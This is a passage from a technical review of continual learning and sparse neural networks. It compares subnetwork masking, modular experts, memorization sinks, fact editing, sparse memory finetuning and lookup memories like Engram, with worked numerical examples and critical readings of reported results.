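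In task-incremental tests, Vahedifar and colleagues found zero backward transfer, meaning that learning later tasks did not change accuracy on earlier ones. The older masking method WSN (Winning SubNetworks, 2022) also scored zero. But the protection has to be complete, because accuracy dropped sharply when Vahedifar and colleagues let just 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change.

### How quickly the free units run out

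Suppose that a layer has 1,000 units and each task reserves 20% of those that are still free:

| Task | Free before | Reserved | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 410 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 328 |

After five tasks that each take 20% of the units still free, about 33% (0.8⁵) of the layer is left. If each task took 20% of the whole layer instead, none would be left. Taking a share of the free units never uses up the layer, but later tasks get very few units. The tenth gets 27 and the twentieth gets 3.

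Connections are even scarcer if the subnetworks are fully isolated, so that each task's units connect only to one another. Of the million possible connections between two such layers, the first task then has 200 × 200 = 40,000 and the fifth has about 6,700. All five tasks together use only 10%. If the fifth task's units can also receive input from the frozen units of earlier tasks, they have about 55,000 incoming connections, eight times as many.

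Vahedifar and colleagues let masks overlap, so a task can use units already frozen for an earlier one. On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, task-incremental accuracy was 71.7% when each task could use 3% of all the network's filters, 76.2% with 10% and 79.8% with 50%. The 50% setting depends on overlap, because two tasks would otherwise fill the network. Larger shares brought no meaningful improvement.

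More tasks still lowered accuracy. When the same data was split into 20 tasks, the best result was 71.9%, even though each task had only five classes to choose from instead of ten. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 57.8% with ten tasks to 50.5% with 20 and 40.2% with 50. A shortage of free units would produce this decline, but smaller tasks also give the network less data for learning useful features, so the decline doesn't measure capacity alone. The usual way to avoid running out of units is to add more for each new task, as progressive neural networks do, but this makes the network larger with every task.

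### Choosing the right units at test time

A mask protects a task only if the network knows when to use it. Only in the task-incremental setting does the tester supply that information. Vahedifar and colleagues tested both settings with ten tasks:

| Data | Task-incremental | Class-incremental | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 54.7% | 0.69 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 74.8% | 45.7% | 0.61 |
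| ImageNet | 57.8% | 41.3% | 0.71 |

If the same outputs produced both scores, the ratio would mean that, of the images the network classifies correctly when it is given the task label, it also identifies the right task for between 61% and 71% without the label. This is only a rough interpretation, because the networks may differ between the two settings. EWC, which protects weights with a penalty instead of freezing them, fell much further on CIFAR-100, from 50.6% to 12.9%. WSN has no class-incremental result in the comparison because it needs the task label.

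The class-incremental results also contain two inconsistencies. Vahedifar and colleagues report a backward transfer of −0.04 on CIFAR-100, which would mean almost no forgetting. But their task-by-task results show accuracy on the first ten classes falling from 90.0% to 35.6% by the time the network had learned nine tasks. Accuracy on the eight earlier tasks fell by an average of 29 points. Some of that drop reflects having to choose among 90 classes instead of 10, rather than damage to old knowledge, but it is still much larger than the reported backward transfer suggests. The ImageNet accuracy is also given as 41.3% in one table and 39.4% in another. DyTox, a competing method that stores 20,000 old images, scored 40.2%, so the new method did better only if the higher figure is correct.

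Another approach is to have the network infer the task. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal et al., 2022) gives each unit several extra sets of weights, modelled on the active dendrites of biological neurons. Each set responds to a context vector representing the current task, and the strongest response determines a factor between 0 and 1 that scales the unit's activation. An activation of 2 becomes 1.9 if the strongest response is 3, and 0.24 if it is −2. A top-k rule then keeps only the k largest activations, so each context tends to select its own subnetwork.

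During training, the context is the average of the task's images. At test time, the network compares a new image with the stored averages and uses the closest one. Iyer and colleagues tested this on permuted MNIST, in which every task has the same ten digits but scrambles the pixels in a different fixed order. This test is easier than a class-incremental one because each scrambling produces a very different average image, which makes the task easy to identify, and because the network never has to choose between classes from different tasks. Good results therefore don't show that the method could tell two groups of similar animals apart.

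*Dynamically Modular and Sparse General Continual Learning* (Varma, Arani and Zonooz, 2023) introduced Dynamos, in which a network learns to activate a subset of its units for each input instead of using a separate mask for each task. Similar inputs activate overlapping subsets, so the network can process a photograph of a truck with units it trained on cars in an earlier task, without being told the task. However, later training can still change those units. Dynamos also rehearses stored examples from earlier tasks, so its accuracy reflects both rehearsal and the choice of units.

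### One module for each class

A network doesn't need a separate step to select a module if it runs every module on every input. In *The Neural Division of Labor*, Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026) built a network in which shared convolutional layers feed a separate group of hidden units for each class. Each group, which they call an expert, connects only to the output for its own class. The network predicts the class with the strongest output, which also selects the module.

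They train the network to keep its activity in the correct expert by minimising

loss = log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct expert).

If the correct expert contributes 8 out of a total of 10, the loss is 0.22; if it contributes 2, the loss is 1.61. After training, the weights are transferred to a spiking network, whose units communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values. It reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST with 272,000 parameters, the same accuracy as a dense network with 460,000.

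In the forgetting test, the network learned some of the digits, then the rest, and then had to choose among all ten. Bazhenov and colleagues froze the experts for the old digits and rehearsed those digits using one average image of each, with random noise added, instead of the original training images. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 90% however they divided the digits, compared with 20–30% for an ordinary dense network that rehearsed the same averages.

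This comparison combines the effects of separate modules, the special loss and freezing, since the dense network had no frozen weights. In one test, the network learned nine digits and then the tenth without freezing the old experts, and its accuracy on the first nine fell to about 40%. Separate connections were not enough to protect the old experts, because the loss penalises any activity in the wrong expert and so training on a new digit still changes their weights.

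When the digits arrived one at a time, the dense network ended at about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The modular network ended at 54% according to the text but about 40% according to the figure caption, both far below the 98% it reached when it learned all the digits together. Frozen experts keep their responses, but they are never trained to adjust the strength of those responses relative to experts added later. Rehearsing the averages can correct this only by adjusting the new experts.

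Having one expert per class also limits what the classes can share. In this design they share only the convolutional layers, so a feature that the hidden units learn for a 3 can't help recognise an 8.

### Letting subnetworks share what they learn

In early experiments, Vahedifar and colleagues fully isolated tasks by barring new ones from using frozen units. Accuracy was substantially worse than when new tasks could read from those units. Reading lets a later task use what an earlier one learned without changing the frozen weights, so it is safe for the earlier task. Because those weights stay frozen, learning the later task can't improve performance on the earlier one.

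In the sparse-memory network of Bricken and colleagues, different tasks tend to use different units, so one task can't easily build on another. Xue and colleagues address this isolation with selective subnetwork distillation, in which the network learns from a copy of itself.

At the end of each task, the method saves a copy of the network, called the teacher, and counts how often each of its hidden units won the top-k competition. It selects the most frequent winners, ten units in the recommended setting with k = 10. The network then learns the next task by minimising

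loss = 0.7 × classification loss + 0.03 × mismatch on the selected units + 0.27 × mismatch on the outputs.

The method computes both mismatches between the network and the teacher on images from the new task, so it needs no stored images. If the teacher was trained on cats and dogs and the new image shows a truck, the teacher still gives the image some score for "cat" and some for "dog". Matching those scores stops the network from lowering its scores for the old classes whenever it gets an image of a new class.

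The method improved class-incremental accuracy on all three datasets. These are the results with 10,000 units and k = 10:

| Method | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-memory network | 71% | 32% | 53% |
| With selective distillation | 81% | 43% | 57% |
| With selective distillation and EWC | 87% | 52% | 86% |

On Split CIFAR-10, the average accuracy loss on earlier tasks fell from 18 to 12 points. A frozen encoder processed the images, so these results have the same limitation as the earlier ones.

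The gain is less impressive compared with other results on the same test. Bricken and colleagues reached 86% on Split CIFAR-10 by adding EWC to the sparse-memory network without distillation, so distillation adds about 1 point when EWC is already used. With 1,000 units, the network with both EWC and distillation scored 80%, below the 83% that Bricken and colleagues reported without distillation. The method also loses an advantage of the original network, which didn't require information about when a task ended.

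It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from sharing between subnetworks. The loss weights the outputs nine times as heavily as the selected hidden units, and matching a teacher's outputs is known to reduce forgetting in dense networks. Better retention of old classes would raise the final accuracy even if no new task benefited from an old one. A direct test of sharing would measure whether earlier learning helps the network learn a new task faster or from fewer examples.

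### New domains in language models

A designer can also reserve parameters in a language model by adding an expert for each new domain, such as law or medicine, and training only that expert. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) list several such methods in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, but they tested a weaker but more common approach that reserves no parameters and relies only on the model's ordinary routing for separation.

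A standard mixture of experts routes tokens only in its feed-forward layers, so every token uses the same attention weights and training on any token changes them. Chu and colleagues also divided the attention layers in their model, NESTOR. Each block of layers has eight columns, each with its own attention weights and experts. A router sends each token to several columns, from three in the first block to all eight in the last. Another router then picks experts within each chosen column. A token exchanges information only with other tokens in the same column.

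They compared this nested model with a standard mixture of experts and with a dense transformer. Both sparse models use about 500 million parameters per token and store 2.4 billion. The dense model has about a billion and uses them all. After pretraining on general web text, each model trained separately on half a billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German. The routers of the sparse models stayed frozen. Chu and colleagues measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original web text, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). These are the averages over the four domains:

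| | Nested | Mixture of experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss on the new domain | 0.732 | 0.734 | 0.735 |
| Forgetting | 0.254 | 0.261 | 0.316 |
| Forgetting with 25% old data | 0.073 | 0.076 | 0.087 |

All three models learned the new domains equally well. The dense model forgot 21% more than the mixture of experts, and the nested model forgot 3% less. The mixture of experts' uncertainty rose by 0.261 nats, as if it had gone from choosing among 16.6 equally likely tokens to choosing among 21.6.

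Replaying old data reduced forgetting much more than the choice of model did. When a quarter of the training tokens came from the original web text, forgetting fell by about 70% in all three models, while the improvement on the new domain shrank by only about 6%. The dense model with replay forgot about a third as much as the nested model without it. Replay reduced the mixture of experts' forgetting by 0.185 nats, which is more than three times that model's advantage over the dense model and about 26 times the nested model's advantage over the dense model.

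The nested model's advantage of 0.007 nats may be due to chance. Each setting had only one run, and Chu and colleagues report that a smaller model's pretraining loss varied by about 0.01 nats between random seeds. But the nested model did forget less in all four domains, with and without replay. The gap between the dense and sparse models is larger, though architecture might not explain all of it. The dense model used twice as many parameters per token, had fewer than half as many in total, and had no frozen routers.

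A model whose loss rises less can still finish with a higher loss. With replay, the dense model finished with a loss of 2.866 on the old text and the mixture of experts with 2.886, because the dense model had started lower. The nested model finished lowest, at 2.851.

The routing helps explain why the nested design made so little difference. Chu and colleagues analysed a simplified one-layer model in which a new domain uses only one column. The other columns never change, so the material they handle is not forgotten. In the trained model, however, the choice of column carried only 0.05 of a possible 2.32 bits of information about which of five collections a text came from. German text and code therefore pass through nearly the same mix of columns as ordinary web text, and training on them changes all the columns.

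The columns differ from one another. When Chu and colleagues gave each token the column assignment of another token in the same sequence, the loss of the 500-million-parameter model rose by 0.74 nats. But the columns' specialities don't follow the boundaries between domains. The choice of expert was only slightly more informative about the collection, at 0.28 bits within a column and 0.25 bits in the standard mixture of experts. This fits the earlier finding that an expert covers many topics.

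Token assignments still changed with the routers frozen, because training changed the activations that the routers receive. In the standard model, 22% of the tokens in the new domain went to a different set of experts. In the nested model, 5% went to different columns and 26% to different experts within the columns.

Routing of this kind uses few parameters for each token but doesn't reserve any for a particular domain. Training on half a billion tokens can therefore update almost every expert. In the comparison, ordinary routing reduced forgetting only modestly, much less than training on a mix with one quarter old data. The comparison doesn't show how much a language model would gain from experts that a designer reserves and freezes.

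## Single examples and facts stored in few parameters

An expert in a language model covers many topics, and a reserved subnetwork handles a whole task. Networks also learn single facts, such as which country a city is in, and single examples, such as a photograph with the wrong label. If only a few parameters store a fact or example, a user could correct or delete it without retraining the whole network, and could add new facts by changing only a few other parameters.

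### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a transformer's feed-forward layer as a memory made of keys and values. Without the biases, the layer computes

y = Σ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the token's vector, φ is a function such as ReLU, kᵢ contains the weights leading into unit i, and vᵢ contains the weights leading out of it. The key kᵢ determines which inputs activate the unit, and the activation determines how much of the value vᵢ goes into the output. Kanerva's memory has nearly the same form, but with fixed random keys. Geva and colleagues conjecture that each key detects a pattern in the preceding text, and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow this pattern. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025),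 the layer typically has four times as many units as x has entries. A model with vectors of 2,048 numbers would then have 8,192 memories per layer.

Suppose that a model has to continue the text "Paris is located in", and that attention has already collected the relevant information in the last token's vector. Its entries stand for a French city, an Italian city and a question about location, so x = (1, 0, 1). Three ReLU units process it:

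| Unit | Key | Bias | Activation | Effect of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | adds 4 to the score of "France" |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | would add 4 to the score of "Italy" |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | adds 1 to the score of "the" |

"France" gets the highest score, and the fact that Paris is in France depends on unit 1.

In a real model, recall can take several layers. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who translated a model's internal vectors into words. They followed the vector for the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, it represented a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it represented a title held by royal women, by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and by layer 6 Diana herself. A key that detects Diana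 can therefore work only after earlier layers have combined the tokens of her name.

### Knowledge neurons and the editing of facts

Dai and colleagues (2022) reported "knowledge neurons", feed-forward units responsible for individual facts. They tested this by raising or lowering these units' activations and checking whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that this kind of test doesn't show whether changing other units would have worked just as well. In the example, doubling unit 1's activation raises its contribution to "France" from 4 to 8, but a unit in a later layer could also add 4.

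Hase and colleagues compared two methods that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The first, causal tracing, estimates where a model holds a fact:

1. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The experimenter copies the original outputs of a few neighbouring feed-forward layers into the noisy run. If the probability rises to 0.462, those layers have recovered half of the loss.

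The second method, ROME, edits a fact by changing the outgoing weights of one feed-forward layer so that the key for a subject retrieves a new value. For example, it can make the key for Paris retrieve a value that favours "Italy".

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. Edits should work best where a fact is stored, but they did not work best at the layers that tracing identified. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

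One reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. An edit can also succeed without changing the original memory. If a later layer adds 9 to the score of "Italy", the model answers "Italy" even though unit 1 still adds 4 to "France".

The two methods agreed somewhat better when Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to match the tracing procedure, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to still give the true answer. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than tracing did. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study how a model recalls facts, but not a guide to where to edit them.

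### Finding memorised labels in image classifiers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used wrong labels to find where image classifiers store individual examples. They gave a random wrong label to 10% of the training images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Unlike a fact about Paris, which may appear in thousands of documents and fit with many other facts, a wrong label on one image appears once and follows from nothing else in the data, so a network that reproduces it must have memorised it.

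Earlier studies had suggested that networks memorise examples in their last few layers. To test this, Maini and colleagues took a network trained on some mislabelled images, reset one layer to its initial weights, froze the others, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

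For each image, they then repeatedly removed the individual unit that mattered most for its prediction, until the prediction changed. They favoured units whose removal did little harm to predictions on other images, and added noise to the input to avoid exploiting tiny, meaningless changes. In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the prediction took an average of 5.1 removals for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical units were scattered over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image.

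The number of removals is only an indirect measure of storage, because it may also depend on how close a prediction already was to changing. A cat labelled "truck" still looks like a cat, so much of the network probably supports the answer "cat", and a small disturbance may be enough to restore it. A typical cat with the right label has no such strong competing answer. This may account for part of the difference between 5.1 and 15.7.

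### Forcing memories into chosen units

Maini and colleagues also trained networks to store memorised labels in units chosen in advance. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps some units active for every image and assigns each image a few extra units from a shared pool. Suppose a layer has ten units. Units 1 to 4 are always active, and one photograph also activates units 6 and 9 every time it appears in training. Another photograph might activate units 5 and 9 as well as the first four. After training, the experimenter silences the shared pool, units 5 to 10, for all images.

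The general units receive gradients from every image, so they mostly learn features that many images share. The extra units receive gradients from fewer images and can more easily keep what is peculiar to one of them. Silencing the extra units removed nearly all of the memorised wrong labels:

| Data | Wrong labels reproduced, before → after | Accuracy on correctly labelled training images | Accuracy on test images |
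|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

After the removal, the networks reproduced fewer wrong labels than random guessing would, presumably because they now recognised what the images showed. They also forgot some images with supposedly correct labels, most of which were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original data. On CIFAR-10, networks with ordinary dropout or sparse connections still memorised over 99% of the wrong labels, so limiting the number of active units or connections was not enough to prevent memorisation.

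The removal experiment shows that an ordinary network's prediction depends on a few units, although other units may hold part of the same information. Example-tied dropout forces memories into known units, which shows that training can concentrate them there but not that ordinary training does.

### Memorization sinks for repeated text

Language models often memorise passages that are repeated many times in their training data, which creates privacy and copyright problems. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested whether such passages are easy to remove from an ordinary model. They trained one model on 20,000 short children's stories and another 100 stories repeated 128 times. For a second model, they attached random sequences of tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two methods to find and remove the units responsible for the repeated material.

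Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when they removed natural stories than when they removed random tokens. One method removed the random tokens very effectively but was less effective on the stories. This is probably because the model uses its general knowledge of language to memorise a story but can't use it for random tokens. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model, gradient descent doesn't converge to a solution that separates memorisation from general knowledge.

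The next experiment used a version of gradient routing that trained one set of units (the memorisation units) only on repeated stories and the rest (the general units) only on other text. The general units learned less because they got no training from the repeated stories. They also came to depend on the memorisation units, which stayed active during training, so removing the memorisation units made the model worse on new text.

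A memorization sink avoids both problems by controlling which units are active, as in example-tied dropout. In the first experiments, 70% of the feed-forward units were active for all text and 30% served as sinks. Each sequence activated 30% of the sinks, selected by its identification number. A layer of 1,000 units would therefore have 700 shared units and 300 sinks, with 90 of the sinks active for each sequence. Two unrelated sequences would share about 27 active sinks, so no sequence has exclusive use of its sinks.

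Between two repetitions of a story, training on other text updates all the shared units and tends to erase what they stored about the story. Any given sink is inactive for much of that text, so the sinks keep more of the story. When the story returns, the sinks help to predict it, which leaves less error for the shared units to correct. General patterns remain in the shared units because many sequences reinforce them.

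Ghosal and colleagues found that removing the sinks raised the loss on repeated stories to about two thirds of the loss in a model that hadn't memorised them. Loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on mostly web text with some repeated stories. In these models, removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories, without harming performance on new text. The remaining gap suggests the shared units still held some memories. Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could extract those memories.

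The method also needs to give a sequence the same identification number each time it appears. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong number, but much less well when 50% did. Real documents often reappear with small changes, so consistent numbering could be difficult.

### Memory layers and product keys

Memorization sinks use ordinary feed-forward units. A memory layer replaces or supplements these with a much larger table of keys and values that training can adjust. Each key-value pair is called a slot, and each token reads only a few slots:

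1. The layer turns the token's vector into a query q.
2. It finds the k slots whose keys have the largest inner products with q.
3. It converts these k scores into proportions that add up to one, as a mixture of experts does.
4. It adds up the values of the selected slots in these proportions, then scales the entries of the result according to the token's vector.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model whose memory has about a million slots, each holding a value of 1,024 numbers. For each token, four sets of queries each select 32 slots, so the model reads at most 128 slots, or about 131,000 of the memory's billion value parameters. The memory replaced a feed-forward layer that used all 50 million of its parameters for every token.

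Comparing each query with a million keys would be slow. Product keys avoid this by building each key from two halves. Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million possible pairs with one half from each list, and each pair addresses one slot. The layer splits the query in the same way, so a slot's score is the sum of two half-scores.

Suppose k is 2, the best half-scores in list A are 5 and 3, and the best in list B are 4 and 1. The four combinations score 9, 7, 6 and 4, so the layer reads the slots that score 9 and 7. It doesn't have to check any other combinations, because a slot whose first half isn't among the best k in list A can't outscore the k slots that combine a better first half with the same second half. The same holds for list B. With k = 32, the layer compares 2,000 half-keys and adds 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of scores instead of comparing a million full keys.

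### Sparse memory finetuning

A model can still forget even if it reads few slots per token, because a batch of text can read tens of thousands of different slots, some of which help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots that the batch uses unusually often.

They rank slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. Slot i gets the score

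(c(i) / C) × log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)],

where c(i) is the number of times the current batch reads the slot, C is the total number of reads in the batch, B is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches, similar to the model's original training data.

For example, if slot 1 accounts for 5% of the reads in a batch and appears in 900 of 1,000 background batches, its score is 0.05 × 0.105 = 0.005, using natural logarithms. If slot 2 accounts for 2% of the reads but appears in 9 background batches, its score is 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.092, so it ranks much higher. The method then updates the values of the t highest-ranking slots and freezes all other parameters, including the keys. All slots read for the batch still contribute to the output. The ranking uses only the current batch and the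 background sample, so it needs no information about task boundaries.

Lin and colleagues compared this with two common ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on new material. Full finetuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix, which has 4.2 million weights, two thin matrices of rank 16 have 65,536 weights in total. LoRA therefore trains few parameters, but they affect every input.

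In the first test, the models learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one after another. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one fact, and the sparse method updated 500 slots per batch. Forgetting was the fall in F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones, on a different set of questions called NaturalQuestions:

| Method | Fall in F1 on NaturalQuestions |
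|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, with 10,000 slots updated per batch. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but the sparse one again forgot much less.

Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other two. With plain gradient descent, LoRA reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions, where the model probably started at about 0.14. That is a fall of roughly a third, so the 71% fall partly reflects how aggressively LoRA had to be trained to exceed 0.7 on the new facts. The sparse method also exceeded 0.7, and with AdamW it still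 forgot less than the other two, so the optimiser doesn't explain the whole difference.

Much of the benefit comes from how the method selects which slots to update. The memory layer alone doesn't explain it, since the model with that layer forgot severely when Lin and colleagues trained all its weights. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than updating only the top-ranked ones, with similar learning. Ranking slots by c(i) alone also caused more forgetting, and the model learned less when the method could update only 50 slots.

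Lin and colleagues estimated how many slots a fact uses by counting those that the model read both for every paraphrase of the fact and for the question about it. They typically found between 100 and 500, but learning a fact often required updating far fewer. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, the count was 169, but the model had to update only 25 slots, containing about 26,000 parameters, to answer correctly. This shows how few parameters are enough to write a new fact, but not where a model stores the facts it learned in its original training.

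### Adding memory to existing models

Lin and colleagues trained their model with a memory layer from the start, but most existing models don't have one. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (April 2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues put memory layers in place of three feed-forward layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. This damaged the model, so they first trained only the new layers on general instructions to restore its abilities. They then trained it on new facts by updating selected memory slots.

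They also proposed ranking slots by a score based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A slot's score is p log(p/q), where p is its share of the reads in the batch and q is its estimated share in the background text. A slot with 2% of the reads in the batch and 0.01% in the background scores 0.106, while one with 5% and 3% scores 0.026.

Goyal and colleagues report that the sparse method learned new facts within a few hundred steps and forgot little. TF-IDF preserved old knowledge better when the model learned from TriviaQA, and the KL ranking was better with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. With full finetuning, the model learned little and got worse at mathematics problems. The poor learning suggests that the finetuning settings were not well chosen, so this comparison is weak. The paper doesn't include a comparison with LoRA, and it gives conflicting descriptions of the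 training data.

A more careful test by the same four researchers followed in May. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, either replaced three feed-forward layers of the same model with memory layers or kept them and added the memory's output to theirs. Each memory had 128 × 128 = 16,384 slots, and each batch updated at most 512 of them. The model trained on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four choices per question. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, and accuracy on TriviaQA showed how much it forgot:

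| Method | Medical exam | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Replaced layers, KL ranking | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| Added memory, KL ranking | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Added memory, TF-IDF ranking | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Replacing the layers, as the April study had done, caused considerable forgetting and little learning. The added memory largely avoided forgetting, but with the KL ranking it learned only about half as much as LoRA, and with TF-IDF it learned almost nothing. A model can always forget less by learning less, so a fairer comparison would stop training LoRA when it reaches 36.9% on the medical exam and measure its forgetting at that point. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the sparse method gives a better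 trade-off, as Lin and colleagues found when they varied the settings of all three methods.

The four researchers, at the University of Michigan, worked independently of Lin's team at Meta. Their results support the claim that sparse updates cause little forgetting, but not the claim that they learn as much as the other methods. But their model and memory were much smaller than those of Lin's team, and the memory layers were new to the model. No third group appears to have published a replication yet.

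### Skills, conflicting facts and longer sequences

Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning, and they acknowledge that a system can already handle new facts by retrieving documents and adding them to the prompt. They hope sparse updates will also help with skills such as programming, where retrieval is less useful. Skills may be harder to store this way because each applies to many different inputs. The slots a skill needs might also be used often when the model processes the background text, and the ranking would then keep them from being updated.

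The three studies of sparse memory finetuning also don't test new facts that contradict old ones. Suppose a model has stored the name of a country's prime minister, and the country elects a new one. The ranking selects slots that are characteristic of the new text, whether or not they hold the old name, and the old name may also be in layers that stay frozen. The updated slots would have to outweigh the old name however the question is phrased. CounterFact, the dataset that Hase and colleagues used, tests for this problem by replacing true facts with false ones. It checks whether an edit that moves Paris to another country also works for paraphrases and leaves Marseille in France.

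A sequence of 1,000 facts is also short compared with years of use. If each fact updated 500 of a million slots at random, the later facts in that sequence would update about 39% of the slots used by the first fact. After 10,000 facts, the share would be over 99%. Real updates aren't random, and unrelated facts may use different slots, but related facts could overlap sooner. The method doesn't reserve slots, so it can't guarantee that new facts will leave earlier ones intact.

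### Large lookup memories in 2026

Cheng and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, proposed a different kind of memory in January 2026. Their module, Engram, uses only the text to look up entries in a large table. Hash functions, which are fixed calculations, turn the last two tokens and the last three tokens into row numbers. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, which makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows. A gate with a value between 0 and 1 then reduces the retrieved entry's effect if it doesn't match the current context. In the paper's examples, the gate's value is high at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great".

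The tokens determine which rows of the table are needed, so the computer can start fetching those rows early. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters outside the graphics processor's memory, text generation slowed by less than 3%.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which each token used 3.8 billion. One was a standard mixture of experts. The other had fewer experts and used 5.7 billion parameters for Engram tables in two layers. The memory raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They think the lookups spare the early layers from assembling familiar names and phrases, as in the Diana example, and leave more layers for reasoning. Smaller models did best when the memory had about 20% to 25% of the parameters that a token doesn't use.

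Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in the trained model to find out what it stored. TriviaQA performance fell to 29% of its original level, while reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, stayed at 81% to 93%. They conclude that the memory is the main store of factual knowledge. But the standard model, which has no such memory, answered nearly as many TriviaQA questions, so a network can also store most of these facts in its other parameters. The rest of the network had also learned to rely on the memory, so switching it off may have prevented later layers from recognising names they stored facts about. Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch between training and testing can distort the results.

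Engram learns its table together with the rest of the model, and Cheng and colleagues did not test whether users could add facts later without causing forgetting. *TF-Engram* (2026) comes closer to allowing this. It builds a table of phrases from a collection of texts and adds the retrieved entries to the internal vectors of an existing model, without training the model. New entries can't overwrite the model's weights, but they can still change its answers wherever a stored phrase appears.

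## Networks trained with few connections

Explaining how a network uses a fact requires following the computation from unit to unit, not just finding the few parameters that hold the fact. Ordinary networks have too many connections for a person to do this. In a transformer whose token vectors have 2,048 entries, each feed-forward unit has 2,048 incoming weights, nearly all nonzero. If only nine were nonzero, a person could look up what those nine entries represent and work out what the unit computes.

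With weight sparsity, a unit has the same few connections for every input, so a full account of the unit has to cover only those few, even if every unit in the previous layer is active. With sparse activation but dense weights, only 10 of a layer's 1,000 units might be active for any one input. Explaining the network's output for that input involves only those ten units, but the next input may activate ten others, so a full account of a unit in the next layer still has to cover all 1,000 connections leading into it. The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that zero weights rule out interference weights, the unwanted connections between features.

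Brain-inspired modular training also left few connections, but only in networks small enough to draw. Later work applied the idea to language models.

### Training with most weights at zero

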